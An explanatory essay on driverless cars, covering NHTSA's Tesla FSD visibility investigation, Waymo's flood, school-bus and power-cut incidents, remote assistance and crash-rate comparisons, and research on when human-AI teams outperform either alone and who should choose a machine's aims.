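Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, controls the car while a person watches the road and stays ready to take over. Tesla began moving it from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. It also added software to warn the driver when the cameras were no longer working well.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Tesla's FSD in October 2024, after four crashes in reduced visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports nine such crashes by March 2026, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no warning until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each of them, FSD had lost track of a vehicle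 ahead or never detected it.

Tesla has since updated the warning software, and its own analysis concluded that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. Tesla has also said that a new way of processing the cameras' raw signal eliminates the glare problem, but in March NHTSA did not know when Tesla had introduced this or which cars had it.

NHTSA then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the step that typically comes before a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues* reports that the investigation now covers 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million. The investigation appeared to still be open in early December 2026.

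In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla how far its cameras could detect objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It also requested everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". It asked why a 2024 update had changed a visibility warning from red to yellow and removed its chime, and whether chief executive Elon Musk's public statement that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" was accurate. The answers were due on 12 August.

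The evidence so far does not show whether FSD crashes more often than people do in the same conditions. Nine crashes among millions of cars could be a high or a low rate, depending on how far the cars drove in glare and fog. NHTSA asked for monthly mileage but did not request a breakdown by weather. It also believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

Whatever the crash rate, the design has a weakness. The driver is the backup for the cameras, but sun and fog affect human eyes too, so both can fail at once. A late warning makes this worse, because the driver may have been relying on the car until then. Tesla's Cybercab has no such backup. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that Tesla put a small number of these cars, which have no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September.

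### Failing to see and failing to judge

If a camera cannot detect a car in front of the sun, we learn little about whether computers are good at strategy. A chess engine would also play badly if someone hid half the board from it. But once a system has evidence that its view is poor, it needs judgement to decide whether to slow down, stop, or carry on without knowing that the road is clear. The fault that NHTSA alleges in FSD lies between a failure of sensing and a failure of judgement. It alleges that the cameras lost sight of the road and the system failed to detect this, so it could not choose a more cautious response.

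A Waymo car's response to a flood in San Antonio, Texas, is a clearer example of poor judgement. On 20 April 2026, the empty car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Nobody was hurt, according to The Next Web (2026). Waymo recalled the software in all 3,791 affected vehicles because, on faster roads, they might slow down for such water but not stop.

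Better sensors might have measured the depth of the water, but the car already had enough information to stop. Stopping was a choice under uncertainty, like slowing for a blind crest, and the software chose wrongly. Suppose that driving through safely saves 5 minutes and getting stuck is as bad as losing 500 minutes. Going on is then worthwhile only if the chance of getting stuck is below about 1%, so a car that can't rule out deep water should turn round.

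People misjudge bad conditions too. They regularly drive into floods, and they crash more often per kilometre in rain and snow than in dry weather. When they can't see well, they can use other clues besides the feel of the car. Tyres sound different on a wet road, and snow on the roof of an oncoming car is a sign of snow ahead. A computer with microphones and cameras can detect these clues too, but somebody has to design or train it to connect them with danger.

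Waymo first responded to the San Antonio incident by restricting its cars' maps and weather rules that same day to keep them away from faster roads that might flood. It was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the recall in May. The November problems occurred on city streets, so they don't show that the restrictions failed on the roads they covered. But the restrictions depend on people predicting where water will collect, and a car that meets an unexpected flood still has to decide for itself whether to stop.

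## Which decisions do people still make for machines, and must they?

When a Waymo car reached the flood in San Antonio, its software chose to keep going, and people at the company then decided which roads the whole fleet should avoid. Driverless taxis divide decisions between people and machines like this every day, so we can use them to see how the delegation claim works in practice.

### Who decides what in a driverless taxi

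| Decision | Who makes it | Kind of strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | the passenger | choice of aim |
| Route | the software, within the company's limits | long-range planning |
| Service area | the company, with regulators' permission | choice of aim and choice under uncertainty |
| Response to a blocked road | the software, sometimes with a person's advice | choice under uncertainty |
| Suspending service | the company or a regulator | choice of aim and choice under uncertainty |

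People make the broadest decisions here, as they should under the delegation claim, but not always because of skill. The passenger picks the destination because it is the passenger's trip. The software plans the route, which is the clearest example of long-range planning in the table.

Regulators can give permission and withdraw it. California's Public Utilities Commission let Waymo into its passenger programmes in four steps between 2019 and 2023, according to a Waymo filing. In November 2026, after robotaxis drove through construction zones, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from freeways until it corrects the problems (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo, which had begun using freeways in five of its service areas, then stopped using them nationwide, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), *Waymo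 pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

### How remote assistance works

Remote assistance is advice or permission that a person at a distance gives to a driverless car, which still drives itself. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes the process:

1. The software meets something it cannot interpret with confidence, such as an odd arrangement of traffic cones, and sends a question about which lane the cones close.
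2. An agent looks at live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has detected. The agent can also rewind the video.
3. The agent answers. In harder cases, the agent can ask the car to use a particular lane or propose a path for it.
4. The software keeps monitoring the road while it waits, because the problem may clear by itself. It then uses the advice or rejects it.
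5. If the car still can't continue, a roadside team comes to collect it.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars in February 2026. The cars drove over four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for every hour that an agent was on duty. An agent driving a car remotely at 20 mph for that hour would cover only about 6% of that distance, so the software must do nearly all the driving.

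Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in driverless-car safety, still objects to Waymo saying that its agents only give advice. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he argues that they are drivers "in a very real sense", even though they don't operate the controls. His objection has some force, because one word from an agent can determine whether a car moves.

Sometimes advice isn't enough and a person has to drive the car. In early 2026 a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, and a police officer got in and drove the car out of the way, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

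### How Waymo's crash record compares with people's

Waymo publishes a running comparison between its cars and human drivers. By the end of June 2026 the cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table shows crashes per million miles.

| Result of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
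|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

Over that distance, average drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death, and Waymo had about three. The gap was widest at junctions, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with an expected 404. It was much narrower for rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with an expected 169. The figures count every crash, regardless of who was to blame, and a careful driver can do less to avoid being hit from behind.

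Waymo's crash figures come from reports that federal rules require. The human figures come from police records in the same counties, and Waymo weights them towards the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because about 32% of them go unreported to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower.

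This is a company's analysis of its own product, but the data are public, the methods have passed peer review and the differences are too large to put down to chance. There are several limits:

- The comparison covers surface streets only, so it does not include the freeways where Waymo ran into trouble in November.
- It does not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.
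- None of the cities gets much snow.
- The cars have not driven far enough for a separate comparison of deaths.
- The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a sober, attentive driver would do better than the benchmark.

Even so, the record strongly supports the premise that machines are good at execution, at least on mapped city streets. It is also evidence against the idea that people are better at every choice under uncertainty, since a driver at a junction has to guess what others will do. But the cars achieved this record with help from remote agents, and it covers only crashes, so it leaves out a car that blocks an ambulance without touching anything.

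### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco's customers and turned off traffic lights across the city. Fortune (2025) described Waymo cars stopping in the middle of junctions and forcing other drivers to swerve around them. Waymo suspended service and resumed it a day later.

The cars were already designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But the software sometimes asked a human agent to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the outage caused a surge of these requests and a backlog.

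A backlog like this can grow quickly. Suppose 70 agents take 30 seconds over each request, so they can handle 140 a minute. At 130 requests a minute, there is hardly any wait. At 200 a minute, the queue grows by 60 every minute, and after ten minutes a new request waits more than four minutes while the waiting cars block the street. The system had relied on people's judgement for rare uncertain cases, but the power cut put many cars in the same uncertain situation at once.

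Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was small. Its main technical change after the outage moved a decision from people to software. The company began giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised to improve its emergency planning and its training for police and fire crews.

Unusual days remained a problem for driverless cars. After Waymo cars added to gridlock on the Fourth of July in 2026, San Francisco's mayor asked California for new rules on driverless cars during emergencies and major events, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

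### The school buses in Austin

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its red signals, and to stay stopped. Waymo's cars sometimes stopped and then set off too early, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). By late November 2025 the Austin school district had documented 19 violations. In one, a car moved off while a student was crossing the road.

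The district asked Waymo to stop running its cars while children travel to and from school. Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 cars but refused to suspend service because it believed its latest fixes were enough, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

On 12 January 2026, after the fix, another car passed a bus in Austin. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US transport safety investigator, reports that the empty car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Its software prompted a remote assistance agent in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals, and the agent answered "No". The car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

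The software's first response was right, and the person's advice made it worse, but the software did not have to follow that advice. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software had estimated a 90% chance that the signals were active, and that agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After a "No", there would still be a 16% chance that the signals were active. Waiting would take a minute or so and driving on could kill a child, so with these numbers the car should have waited, even though the agents are very reliable.

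The problem continued after the recall. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars because most of the incidents had happened after the company said its fix was complete, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports. In hindsight, the school district's request looks wiser than the company's confidence. The disagreement was between people, partly about the facts and partly about how much inconvenience to accept for a given reduction in risk.

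### Can strategy be separated from execution?

Separation works well for a passenger, who can choose a restaurant without knowing how the car will turn left, but less well for a manager deciding whether to run taxis through a storm. Suppose full service is worth 100 points if the cars cope and nothing if they get stuck, while a smaller service on higher ground is worth 60 and is almost certain to work. Full service is the better plan only if the cars have more than about a 60% chance of coping.

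As in a race, the best estimate of that chance may come from the driver, which here is the software. The manager can then compare the plans by simple multiplication. The manager contributes the 100 and the 60, which express how much completed trips matter compared with blocked streets. So the more the planning depends on execution, the closer the human role comes to only choosing the aim.

### Do people improve a machine's decisions?

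Correspondence chess and Formula One leave open whether a person's final call improves on the machine's. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, looked for an answer across many activities. They combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that had each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference as

g = (team's average score − comparison's average score) / standard deviation

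with a small correction for sample size. If scores typically vary by 10 points from person to person, a g of −0.23 means that the team did 2.3 points worse.

On average, the human-AI teams did better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23).

The result depended heavily on which was stronger. Where people were better than the AI, the team beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same set of experiments, in which the AI was equally accurate:

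| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. A rough calculation supports this. If the errors of people and AI were unrelated, exactly one of them would be right on about 48% of the hotel reviews. To reach 69% accuracy overall, people must have chosen the right side in about 60% of those cases. Always siding with the AI would have been right in 69% of them. With the birds, people must have chosen the right side in about 86% of such cases.

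These findings count against the delegation claim because, in more than 95% of the systems studied, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Leaving the decision to the person helped when that person had better judgement than the AI, and such cases become rarer as machines improve. However, most of the tasks were short decisions such as classifying an image, so they provide evidence about choice under uncertainty but little evidence about plans that unfold over months.

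Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Teams of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers with only limited human checking, so some details may be wrong. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments had tested the AI by itself.

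In the 2026 analysis, teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, as the delegation claim recommends. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had fixed such a division in advance, and their average gain was too uncertain to be strong evidence. Neither analysis shows that the person should handle the strategic part.

Practice may matter too. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 result. In a typical study, people made about 30 decisions in one session and never learned which were correct, so they had little chance to discover when the AI was reliable. When people saw both the AI's explanations and the right answers, human–AI teams tended to beat the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = 0.30, though the true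 value could be zero). With explanations but no answers, teams did clearly worse than the better of the two (g = −0.31). No study had deliberately varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain this.

The most encouraging recent result comes from *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026), which analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. People alone got 55.5% right and GPT-4o alone got 71%, but people working with GPT-4o scored higher than either. A weaker model that scored 39% alone still raised people's scores by 16 percentage points. People improved even on questions the model could not solve, so they weren't just copying its answers.

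Conversation seems to have made the difference. When Riedl and Weidmann applied the same method to a study in which people received one-way advice, teams did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. But GPT-4o was far behind the best models of late 2026, and a person can add little to a model that answers nearly every question correctly.

People can also contribute their judgement without having the last word. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which mixed groups of people and AI systems did better than either alone because people and AI systems made different mistakes. This is a good reason to include people in a decision, but not to put them in charge of it.

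### Carter's reply to Kasparov

In the 2017 conversation with Cowen, Kasparov said that intelligent machines would take over the "more menial aspects of cognition" and lift people towards curiosity, creativity, beauty and joy. He accepted that machines would eventually do better at everything people know how to do, but he thought people would keep an advantage in finding new things to do.

The philosopher J. Adam Carter calls the first of these ideas the "Kasparov reply" and criticises it in *Leave it to the Machines?* (2023), an essay for a Cardiff University blog. Carter had found it attractive until AI began to produce passable philosophy and prizewinning pictures. The reply works only if the activities people value most are also the ones machines can't do. That may once have been largely true, but nothing guarantees that it will stay true.

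Carter also argues that an activity doesn't become pointless for people once a machine can do it. For example, chess engines have been stronger than every human player for years, but people still play because winning was never the only reason to play. This defence of the value of human strategy is more durable than the delegation claim because it doesn't depend on people being better at strategy than machines.

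Finally, Carter argues that delegating well is a skill people need to cultivate as machines take over more tasks. A good delegator knows what to hand over reliably and what to keep because doing it is part of a good life. Riedl and Weidmann's results support the practical part of this argument. The people who did best alone did not always do best with AI, and those who were better at working out what information the AI had got more from it, although they were no better at solving problems alone.

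But machines may also be able to have a skill that people need. In remote assistance, the software does the delegating, because it decides when to consult a person. It consulted people too often during the power cut and relied too much on the answer at the school bus. Engineers can correct both faults. The other half of Carter's skill, deciding what belongs in a good life, is harder to hand over because it means choosing an aim.

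### Who should choose the aims?

The best remaining version of the delegation claim is that people choose the aims and answer for the results. This can mean either that only people can do these things or that people should do them even if machines could.

People already partly delegate the choice of aims to machines, so it is hard to argue that only people can choose them. A passenger could ask a car to find somewhere nice for dinner, and the software would choose the destination. A taxi company could tell its software to complete as many trips as possible without exceeding a certain crash rate. The software would then have to settle many smaller aims that people at the company might never consider, such as how long a car may block a lane to pick someone up.

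The passenger still chose dinner and the company still chose trips, but broader instructions leave more decisions to the machine. If a mayor told a system to improve the city's traffic, the system would have to weigh cyclists against drivers and speed against quiet. The machine would then make most of the choices people disagree about, even though people had nominally chosen the aim.

The argument that people ought to choose is stronger because it doesn't depend on their being more skilful than machines. Parents in Austin should have a say in how much risk their children face at a bus stop, even if Waymo's software can estimate that risk better than they can, so the software shouldn't choose the trade-off for them.

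Responsibility is a separate issue. It requires the power to change or stop the machine, but not that a person make each strategic decision. A car cannot explain what went wrong, pay for the damage or change the system, but a company can, even when no person in it made the decision. Waymo recalled its software after its cars passed school buses, although no employee had chosen to pass most of them.

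Keeping decisions for people may also harm others. Waymo's cars have injury crashes at less than a fifth of the average human rate. Someone who insists on driving because the choice should be theirs puts pedestrians at extra risk, so the argument that a decision belongs to one person is weakest when the decision could hurt someone else.

### When approval is a formality

Organisations often try to keep people in charge by having them approve a machine's plans. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns against keeping a person only "ceremonially 'in the loop'". The worry is that approval is only a formality when the person giving it can't tell a good plan from a bad one.

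Suppose a machine produces 1,000 plans, of which 950 are good and 50 are bad. A reviewer who catches 60% of the bad plans and wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones stops 30 bad plans and 95 good ones. The review is worthwhile if a bad plan does more than about three times as much harm as losing a good one. A plan that could kill someone plausibly does that much harm, so an imperfect reviewer can be worth having even when the machine is right far more often than the reviewer.

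A reviewer who can't judge the plans at all and rejects 10% of them at random would stop 5 bad plans and 95 good ones. This helps only if a bad plan does more than 19 times as much harm as a good plan does good. But in that case the machine's plans would do more harm than good overall, and it would be better to stop using it. A reviewer who approves every plan has no effect on which plans are carried out, but can be blamed for the bad ones.

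People can keep real control without judging each plan if they can judge the results. The Austin school district counted 19 violations by Waymo's cars and asked for the cars to stay away at school times, without needing to understand the software. California's regulator could ban the cars from freeways without knowing how to repair them. Such limits are blunt, and they depend on someone having the power to impose them, which the school district lacked. They also work best when harm shows up quickly. If a plan's results take years to appear, people may have to approve it long before they can judge them.
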